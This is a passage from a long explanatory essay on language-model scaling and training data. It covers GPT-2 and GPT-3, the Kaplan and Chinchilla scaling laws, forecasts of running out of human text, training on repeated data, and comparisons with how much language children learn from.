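Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. To find decent text without hiring people to read it, they collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. They removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it, which left about 8 million pages, or 40 gigabytes of text. Even the largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had not learned everything it could from the data, since its predictions were still improving when training stopped.

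GPT-2 set records on seven of eight tests of text prediction without any training on those tests, but its summaries were hardly better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It could translate French into English, though badly, after training on only about 10 megabytes of French, which remained in the data after the team tried to remove all non-English pages.

In May 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 had the same basic design as GPT-2 and more than 100 times as many parameters. About 60% of its training text came from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and the rest came from pages linked on Reddit, two collections of books, and Wikipedia. Hanson's reader had listed almost exactly these sources.

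| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 40 gigabytes, on the order of 10 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| Guessing the last word of a passage | 63% | 76% |
| Answering questions about a passage (people score about 89 out of 100) | 55 | 82 |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 4% | 30% |

The most surprising result in the GPT-3 paper was that the model could often do a task when given a few examples of it in the input, without any change to its parameters. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones did. This supports Lenat's general theory that a system learns new things faster when it already knows a lot.

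GPT-3 was weaker on the kind of knowledge Cyc was meant to supply. Brown and colleagues reported that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that what Lenat attempted, getting machines to represent common sense and reason about it, "still must be done". Today's models answer the cheese question easily, so common sense could be learned from text. Cyc keeps one advantage, because a user can inspect the rules behind each of its conclusions, while the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

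### What the scaling laws measured

Between the two models, in January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured what more data, parameters and computing power each contribute. They trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When data were the limiting factor, the average cost of a prediction was close to

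L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095,

where D is the number of tokens and L uses natural logarithms instead of log₂. For 23 billion tokens this gives 2.1, and for ten times as many it gives 1.7. Each tenfold increase in data lowers the cost by about 20%.

The details of the architecture mattered much less. A network with 6 wide layers had a prediction error within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers. This fits Hanson's view that design is overrated, but only among transformers, a type of network that Google researchers had introduced in 2017. Networks of an older type predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did but predicted later tokens less well, because they made poorer use of text from much earlier in the passage.

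The curve also contradicts part of Lenat's plan. He expected progress to be slow until enough knowledge had been entered by hand, and faster afterwards. In pretraining, returns diminish from the start, and the measurements showed no point at which learning speeds up.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer with ten times the computing power should use only about 1.9 times as much data and use the rest of the increase to train a larger model. For two years, this standard advice implied that text was the input developers were least likely to run short of. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the amount of data should grow as fast as the size of the model.

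### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a LessWrong contributor scored the predictions in the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate by asking whose readers would have been less surprised by what happened. Hanson came out slightly ahead overall, though commenters disputed several of the verdicts.

| Question | Verdict in 2023 | Objection in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky was right that it was not | Hanson's admiration for Cyc suggests he would have expected today's methods to fail |
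| Does AI need human content? | Unclear, perhaps slightly in Hanson's favour | Clearly Hanson, since the most useful systems imitate people |
| Do algorithms matter more than computing power? | Hanson was right to stress computing power | Sending today's papers back to 2008 would have helped more than sending today's chips |
| Can AI systems share what they have learned? | Hanson was right that they can | Developers mostly train each new system from scratch |
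| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Probably not, which favours Hanson | The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came mainly from scale and needed few new ideas of any size |

One commenter was harsher, writing that a prediction may have been astrology all along if people still seriously disagree about how it turned out.

That is too harsh on the question of content. The verdict there looks unclear mainly because the reviewer oversimplified each man's position. Hanson said in 2011 that a machine would have to inherit the knowledge people had accumulated, and that the capacities of future AI would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". Language models support both claims. His two claims about Cyc were wrong. No leading language model was built on it, and machines that learn from ordinary writing arrived without an earlier stage of machines that learned from Cyc.

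Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and that a general method could absorb human knowledge without anyone arranging it first. Next-token prediction is a general method for learning content, though not yet for producing it. But he had the order wrong. In his 2011 scenario, a team finds the key insights and builds an AI, which then takes what it needs from the internet. In practice, learning from human text was a large part of what made AI systems intelligent.

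The reviewer also discussed AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky's best evidence that a machine can do without human content, but countered that the later programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 both needed human data to get started. This is true of DeepMind's StarCraft program, but OpenAI's Dota program started from random play against itself, with some guidance from a scoring rule its developers had written. Language therefore supports Hanson better than games do, because a machine can't derive facts such as the capital of France from a set of rules.

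### Needed, but already there

The result is mixed for the data-bottleneck objection. Its supporters were right that a machine needs an enormous amount of information from outside. Cyc's format was awkward, but the database was also far too small. If each of its 30 million assertions takes about ten tokens to write out, the whole database comes to 300 million tokens, one thousandth of what GPT-3 was trained on.

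But the need for data slowed progress very little, because the data existed. Cyc's staff wrote about 15,000 assertions per person-year, and at that pace GPT-3's training text would have taken 2 million person-years. *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary, recalls that Lenat knew his project might take decades or perhaps centuries. OpenAI needed only to download and filter text that people had written for other reasons. (Some of the cost came later. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.)

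Even if an AI needs a certain kind of data, someone may already have recorded it. Lenat wrongly concluded that common sense had mostly not been written down, because he looked for sentences that stated common-sense facts and overlooked the much larger number that depended on them.

### Did the overhang produce a jump?

Bostrom's overhang was real, but developers used it up gradually and well before AI reached human level, as the commenter had expected in 2014. GPT-2 was trained on roughly 10 billion tokens in 2019, GPT-3 on 300 billion in 2020, and Meta's Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia more than three times over but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text it had prepared. At each stage, developers were limited by how much computing power they were willing to buy, so nobody ever had a machine that could read well but had not yet read much.

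Particular skills improved less smoothly. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly when it saw a few examples first, while a version with 13 billion parameters was right only about half the time. Memorization doesn't explain GPT-3's accuracy, at least for longer sums. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from its test and found only 17, but GPT-3 got 80% of the three-digit additions right.

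Both versions had trained on the same amount of the same mixture of text, so the larger one learned something that had also been available to the smaller one. There could therefore be a different kind of overhang, consisting of what a better learner could still extract from text already used to train earlier models. Its size is unknown, and unlike the unused web text, it would still be there when AI reached human level.

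Neither kind of overhang includes knowledge that nobody has written down. At Jane Street, Hanson told an audience of traders that most employees are useful because they have learned a particular job from colleagues and from practice. Yudkowsky answered that the firm had needed very smart people first. A model trained on the whole web still lacks most of what those traders knew about their own desks. Someone would have to record that knowledge or let the model learn by doing the job.

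## Has AI run out of human text?

By 2022, developers following Kaplan's advice to put most extra computing power into larger models had built several that were bigger than GPT-3 but trained on no more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) then showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Developers who acted on this finding would need far more text, and nobody knew how much there was.

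### The Chinchilla experiments

Training a model takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can double the size of the model only by halving the amount of text. To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

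They analysed the results in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for several lengths of time and noted which one predicted text best for each amount of computing power. Second, they chose nine amounts of computing power and tried many model sizes with each. The best models were mid-sized, because the smallest had too little capacity and the largest used up the computing power after too few tokens. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. The three methods led to nearly the same conclusion, that a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double the amount of text. With ten times the computing power, this means about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended less than twice as many tokens for the same increase.

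Part of the disagreement came from how Kaplan's team measured its results. Training adjusts a model's parameters in smaller and smaller steps, and a run gives its best result only if the steps have become small by the end. Kaplan's team planned all its runs for the same length and took readings partway through, when the steps were still large. This made training on small amounts of text look less effective than it was.

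DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about as much computing power to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion), on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did clearly better on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, scoring 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. The team could afford only this one comparison at that scale. In 2021, a group of forecasters had predicted a best score of 63.4% in June 2023, which Chinchilla beat more than a year early.

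### Was size or text the tighter limit?

The formula they fitted is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the average error in predicting a token, in the same units as in Kaplan's formula. E is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the error added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error added by limited text. A, B, a and b are constants. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

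For Chinchilla, with N = 7 × 10^10 and D = 1.4 × 10^12, this gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

For Chinchilla, the data term was almost twice the size term, so even that model seemed to have been trained on too little text. For Gopher, the data term was nearly five times the size term. The formula implied that no model trained on only 300 billion tokens, however large, could match Chinchilla.

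*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, showed that these constants were wrong. The team reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's results from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart, then fitted the formula again. DeepMind had rounded the exponent b too much, and its fitting program had stopped before finding the best values, which one of the lead researchers confirmed. The published formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and DeepMind's other two methods had also given about 20. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

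| | Size term | Data term | Total cost, including E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, published constants | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla, published constants | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Gopher, corrected constants | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla, corrected constants | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's size term is slightly larger than its data term, and a big enough model trained on only Gopher's text could beat Chinchilla, though it would take an enormous amount of compute. The main finding still holds, because Gopher's data term is more than two and a half times its size term, so DeepMind would have done better to train a smaller model on more text.

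### The objection gets numbers

In July 2022, well before this correction, the writer nostalgebraist used DeepMind's constants to argue in a LessWrong essay, "chinchilla's wild implications", that data, not size, now limited language models. The writer also complained that the research literature was very unclear about how much text was available, and estimated that there wasn't enough good text to train a model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla in the recommended way.

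Critics of a fast takeoff soon used Chinchilla to support the older objection. They reasoned that developers might already be training on a tenth of all books and web pages. If each gain requires many times more data than the last, the other nine tenths would bring only a modest improvement. More computing power and better algorithms would then produce the same models sooner, not better ones. Recording everybody's daily life wouldn't help much either, because people have already condensed what they've learned into books.

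This argument depends on small improvements in prediction bringing only small improvements in ability. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's prediction loss was only 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the exam questions. Ten times as much text would lower Chinchilla's loss by another 0.043, which is more than the difference in loss between the two models. The argument also generalizes from one type of network, trained in one way, to every possible algorithm. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues measured how a transformer learns from text, but their results can't show that a better learner would need as much text.

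### Dating the end of the text

Later in 2022, in *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, projected the growth of training sets and estimated the supply of text. They then estimated the year when training sets would be as large as the supply.

One projection of demand for text continued the past trend, in which the largest language datasets doubled about every 16 months. The other started from the computing power developers were likely to have and used Chinchilla's rule to calculate the matching amount of text.

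On the supply side, they counted text as high-quality if it had passed a filter, such as peer review, Wikipedia's editors or Reddit users' votes. They estimated the amount of text in digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a good training set. This gave about 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion. For text of any quality, their range was about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. They thought a single rich company could probably get 100 trillion, but that quantities near the top of the range would require people worldwide to record their messages, phone calls and video meetings.

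The largest training set in October 2022 contained about 2 trillion words, so reaching 9 trillion would take a little over two doublings, or about three years. The full projections gave a somewhat earlier median date of mid-2024. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that if trends continued, developers would almost surely exhaust the high-quality stock before 2027, while low-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

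They listed several developments that could make the forecast wrong, including better automatic methods for finding good text in low-quality sources. They put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of AI models by 2040 at only about 20%. In a comment on *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, a member of the organisation described a "soft consensus" there that data would probably be a smaller obstacle than computing power, but admitted it was based more on intuition than rigorous research.

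### Why the dates moved

In April 2024 a Stanford University report made headlines by repeating Epoch's warning that the largest models could run out of new text that year. Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that the study's leader didn't expect companies to feel the shortage before the end of the decade. Two months later, Epoch's revised *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 2022 estimate, converted at about 0.8 English words per token, had been roughly 11 trillion tokens.

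Two findings by other researchers explain most of the increase. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better training material than books and papers, and they are far more plentiful. This raised the estimate about fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times without losing much, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The 300 trillion tokens are called "effective" because they include these repeats.

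Villalobos and colleagues now expected developers to start using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The date depends on how far developers depart from Chinchilla's rule, which gives the best model for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running it. A company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model on more text, which Epoch calls overtraining, because each answer then costs less. The text would last until 2027 if developers used five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, but only until 2025 if they used 100 times as many.

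The revised paper also shows how hard it would be to increase the supply of human text. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social media might bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because training sets were growing so fast. Much of that private text is also of poor quality, and using it would violate its writers' privacy.

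### "Peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known statement of the stock claim at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he said that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end" because computing power was growing and data were not. He called data the fossil fuel of AI. CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* quotes him as adding that "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more." OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* recounts that Elon Musk similarly claimed in early 2025 that AI developers had exhausted all human data.

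Sutskever gave no figures or date for the end of pretraining, so this part of his statement is too vague to score. The comparison with fuel is also imperfect, because text, unlike oil, can be used more than once. He said agents and synthetic data might come next, so he was predicting the end of one method rather than the end of progress.

### Have developers used up the text?

Epoch's 2022 forecast was accurate about demand for text but underestimated supply. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 after training it on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. A training set had therefore passed the estimated 9 trillion words of high-quality text within a few months of the forecast's median date. But a year later Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, far above the top of Epoch's 2022 range. (Some of this came from PDF documents, and Alibaba used earlier models to generate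 some of the mathematics and code.) The underestimate was partly due to better filtering, which Villalobos and colleagues had named in advance as a way they could be wrong.

By Chinchilla's rule, 36 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, about 26 times the size of Chinchilla. The limit in nostalgebraist's essay was 1.6 times Chinchilla's size.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
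|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3, larger version (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3, smaller version (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Qwen3, 32-billion version (2025) | 32 billion | 36 trillion | about 1,100 |

The last column shows how much practice has changed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as overtrained to make them cheap to run.

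Epoch's revised forecast can't be judged yet, because its range extends to 2032. Published token counts are still well below 300 trillion, and their growth has recently slowed. GLM-5, a large Chinese model from February 2026, trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, fewer than Qwen3. Epoch AI's page on dataset sizes gives a growth rate of 3.7 times a year. If training sets had kept growing that fast after Llama 3, the largest would now contain nearly 500 trillion tokens.

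The companies with the most capable models don't publish their token counts, so they may be closer to the limit. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that some leading models have up to 100 times as many training tokens per parameter as Chinchilla's rule recommends. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens, two-thirds of Epoch's central estimate. A leading developer may therefore be about to run out of new public text, but Musk's claim that everyone had already run out by early 2025 was wrong, as Qwen3 showed within months.

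Some kinds of text are already scarce. TMTPost reported in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books", July 2026) that AI companies have ordered between 1,000 and a million used books at a time from booksellers, whose sales rose fivefold within months. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the content on the web, and Stan (2026) reported in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets for AI by 2028. Both shortages are mainly of quality and coverage.

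### Does more pretraining still pay?

The gains from more text were always going to shrink. In the corrected formula, each tenfold increase in text removes 57% of the remaining data term. The term is 0.075 at 1.4 trillion tokens, 0.032 at 14 trillion and 0.014 at 140 trillion, so each tenfold increase lowers it by less than half as much as the one before. This is an extrapolation, since DeepMind fitted the formula to runs with no more than 500 billion tokens. If it holds even roughly, most of the benefit of adding text comes long before the text runs out. Predictions of diminishing returns were right, but Kaplan's curve had already shown them in 2020. The forecast that a shortage of text would make the gains shrink faster than this is a stronger claim, and the evidence for it is weak.

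The most frequently cited case is GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports, from Epoch's estimates, that OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Headlines declared that making models larger no longer worked. Transformer describes the limits behind the reduction as temporary, including the time even the richest companies need to build data centres. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead". GPT-5 can't settle whether data is the limit, because testing that would require more computing power than GPT-4.5 used.

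Patel and Han measured more directly what data contribute. They took the best openly published training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Using the 2025 data instead of the 2019 data reduced the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while using the 2025 methods reduced it by a factor of only 3.7.

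Better text, rather than more of it, seems to explain most of the data gain, because the models were too small to need much text. By Chinchilla's rule, the experiment's largest compute budget was enough for only about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 collection had about 9 billion. By 2025 researchers were selecting text with methods such as training a program to predict which pages would improve a model. The gain supports the data objection's premise that data matter more than most people assume, but it weakens the conclusion, since developers got much more out of text that people had already written. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful selection than small ones do. They add that selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so far, after which pretraining would stall unless synthetic data can extend the stock. They had no particular reason to expect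 a stall, but they hadn't tested this.

A developer with no new text could still improve its model for a while by making it larger. Epoch calculated that with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computing power before they levelled off. The gains level off when the size term in the formula has almost disappeared and the data term remains.

### Has AI progress slowed?

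When Epoch published its revised forecast, co-author Tamay Besiroglu compared the search for text to a gold rush. He said the field might struggle to keep up its pace once it had used up the supply of human writing, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* (2024).

The December 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* shows that models have improved faster since the start of 2024 than before, as measured by a single score that combines the results of many tests. During that period, training sets passed the supposed stock of high-quality text and Sutskever declared peak data. The critics who had expected only a modest improvement from the rest of the world's writing underestimated what models would soon be able to do.

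They were wrong partly because they equated AI progress with progress in pretraining. According to Patel and Han, so many of the last two years' gains came from elsewhere that the future of pretraining is no longer the most important question for AI progress. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which models generate their own attempts at problems, so a shortage of text could slow pretraining without slowing AI progress overall.

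Besiroglu's warning was narrower than the critics' prediction, because it concerned what would happen after the text ran out. No developer has publicly reached that point, so the warning is still untested. Epoch's team expected companies to then spend much more on synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning, and expected some of this to succeed.

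## How far can a model get on scarce or repeated data?

A developer that runs out of new text can train on the old text again. Until 2023 most makers of large language models avoided this, and some researchers advised against it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much less models gain from repeated text than from new text. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, or passes over the data.

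In one comparison, two 8.7-billion-parameter models were each trained on about 178 billion tokens. One used 178 billion different tokens once, and the other used 44 billion tokens four times. The model trained on repeated text finished with a prediction error only 0.5% higher.

### What a repeated token is worth

From these runs the team derived a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

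D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats (the number of epochs minus one), and R* is a constant that the team estimated at about 15. Each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four epochs contain three repeats, so they are worth 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)), or about 3.7 epochs of fresh text.

| Epochs | Total value, in epochs of fresh text | Value of the last epoch |
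|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16 | 0 |

Every epoch takes the same amount of computing power, even as the gains shrink, so a developer would normally stop long before the ceiling of 16 epochs. Epoch AI later allowed for a factor of two to five from repeating text, which is within the range where repeats keep most of their value.

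Muennighoff and colleagues also found that they could replace up to half of the training text with Python code without lowering the model's scores on language tasks. Adding an equal amount of code to a stock of text and training on both for four epochs would therefore provide eight times as many useful tokens as one pass over the text alone.

A model also leaves much unlearned after a single pass. With only 100 million tokens, one team got its best results with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as would be optimal for one pass. The error fell by more than half, but the training took about 7,000 times as much computing power. This is direct evidence that developers can extract more from text they have already used.

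### When repetition does harm

Repeating data can cause overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The formula does not account for this, because in it repeats lose their value but never make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw overfitting in some of their runs, including one with 44 epochs, and acknowledged that the formula greatly underestimated the error in such cases.

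Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a correction. They start from Chinchilla's formula, count repeated tokens as if they were new, and then add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. The penalty grows with each repeat, and it grows faster when a large model has little text. The team then tested a more detailed version by training the models that each formula recommended for 500 million tokens and the same amount of computing power:

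| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

A perplexity of 17.7 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among about 18 equally likely tokens.

In 2023, Muennighoff's team advised developers to add epochs faster than parameters, but under the newer formula, it is often better to add parameters faster. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's team had taken from DeepMind's work. When Lovelace's team instead estimated the constants from the Muennighoff team's one-epoch runs, the two analyses agreed.

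The number of epochs a developer can safely use varies with the model and the data. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed close to 4 at every size they tested. For computer code, which is more predictable than prose, it was only about 3. Repeating each batch of text several times in a row did far more damage than returning to it once per epoch.

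### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual training method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs.

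Their first remedy was weight decay, a form of regularisation, which is the general name for methods that discourage memorisation. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Training keeps restoring parameters that capture patterns found in many passages, while the effect of a quirk in one passage fades. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual strength of weight decay. With that change, larger models again performed better across the range the team tested.

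The team then tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. Each model started from different random weights and was trained on the text in a different order. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the team's estimate for a single model of unlimited size. One explanation is that a text may contain several clues that are each enough to predict the next token, and each model tends to rely on just one, often a different one from the other models.

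Kim and colleagues estimate that their methods need 5.17 times less data than the standard one, by extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. Their best single model matched what it would achieve with 2.09 times as much. The standard method already trained on the same data for multiple epochs, so these gains come on top of those from repetition.

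An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. To avoid this, the team had an ensemble generate text and trained one new model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model was one-eighth the size of the ensemble but kept 83% of its advantage.

Kim and colleagues also took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. This comparison favors the ensemble, because the 73-billion-token run used someone else's training settings. Without ensembling, better settings and repeated epochs raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, and they might have helped the larger run too.

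Later work supports the main results. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduces the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Strong decay also makes a model slightly worse when all the text is new, which helps explain why developers with plenty of text had used so little weight decay. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) explains mathematically why ensembles can train on the same text for longer before getting worse.

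Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned these ideas into a contest. Participants get 100 million tokens of web text and as much computing power as they like, and the lowest error on unseen text wins. Within a few weeks, an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total reached an error that would normally require a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Part of this gain may not carry over to other text, because participants keep adjusting their methods to the same test text. The organisers have said that they will eventually replace that text.

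### Do diffusion models learn more from repeated text?

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The hidden tokens change each epoch, so the model has a different prediction task when a sentence is repeated.

In 2025, diffusion models seemed to have a large advantage when training data was scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that they overtake autoregressive models when both train repeatedly on the same limited text and have enough computing power. Another team called diffusion models "super data learners".

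The comparisons had a weakness, however. The ordinary models used the usual weak weight decay, which Kim and colleagues had found to be far too low for repeated text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributed most of the advantage to the random hiding of tokens, and found that ordinary models could match it with other forms of regularisation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, then trained both types with weak and strong weight decay. These are the errors for models with 257 million parameters and 100 million different tokens:

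| Type of model | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Nearly all of the advantage disappeared. The figures for diffusion are upper bounds on the true error, so the remaining difference doesn't show that diffusion is worse. The team also tuned weight decay only for the autoregressive models.

Hiding tokens still helps a little. When Xu and colleagues added it to the training of well-regularised autoregressive models, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, much less than the first comparisons had suggested.

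### A child's hundred million words

Even a tenfold gain looks small next to the difference in how many words models and people learn from. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, and that language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that a person who encounters 30,000 words a day would need 730 years to match GPT-2's training text, and more than 800,000 years to match that of a small Llama model from 2024.

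The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Its main tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese. On the organisers' tests in the first contest, the winning design beat models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried presenting the text in order of difficulty, roughly as a child might encounter it, but this mostly brought little or no improvement.

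The contest is mainly about grammar, so the winning result is less dramatic than it sounds. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes it as a competition to do well on particular tests of syntax. Nearly every sentence contains examples of English grammar, so a model can learn most of it from 100 million words. But it can't learn the boiling point of ethanol from text that never mentions ethanol. Repetition, weight decay and ensembles help a model learn more from its text without adding to what the text covers.

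How much more data a model uses than a person depends on what counts as data. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this a nearly millionfold difference. The published figure for Qwen3 is 36 trillion tokens, which is 180,000 times Patel's estimate for a person.

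Critics object that this leaves out what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including it would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, reducing the gap with Qwen3 to between a hundredfold and a few thousandfold. But Patel doubts that the extra data explains human intelligence, since people who are blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same argument. It is convincing about any single sense but weaker about the senses as a whole, because a blind child still learns from touch, movement and sound.

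Another objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome is far too small to store what a trained model stores. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or at most about 750 megabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Like Mahoney's figures from 2008, this leaves little room for inborn knowledge. Evolution could still have given people a much better way of learning, since a learning procedure can be short, but this would explain the human advantage without removing it.

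Children can also choose what to explore and ask about. In theory, a learner that picks the most informative examples can need exponentially fewer of them, which could explain the entire gap. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* casts doubt on this explanation, because what children actually choose to look at and ask about doesn't seem especially informative.

Chinchilla's formula implies that larger models alone won't close a gap of several thousandfold between how efficiently machines and people learn. Size could explain some of the gap, since the brain has about 100 trillion connections and Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models do learn more from the same text. But by the formula, even an infinitely large model would need about one-ninth as much text to reach the same error as a model with the best balance of parameters and text, or about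 one-seventh with Epoch AI's corrected constants. Patel concludes that people must be on a different curve. The formula describes one type of network that sees each token once, so it can't rule out a better method.

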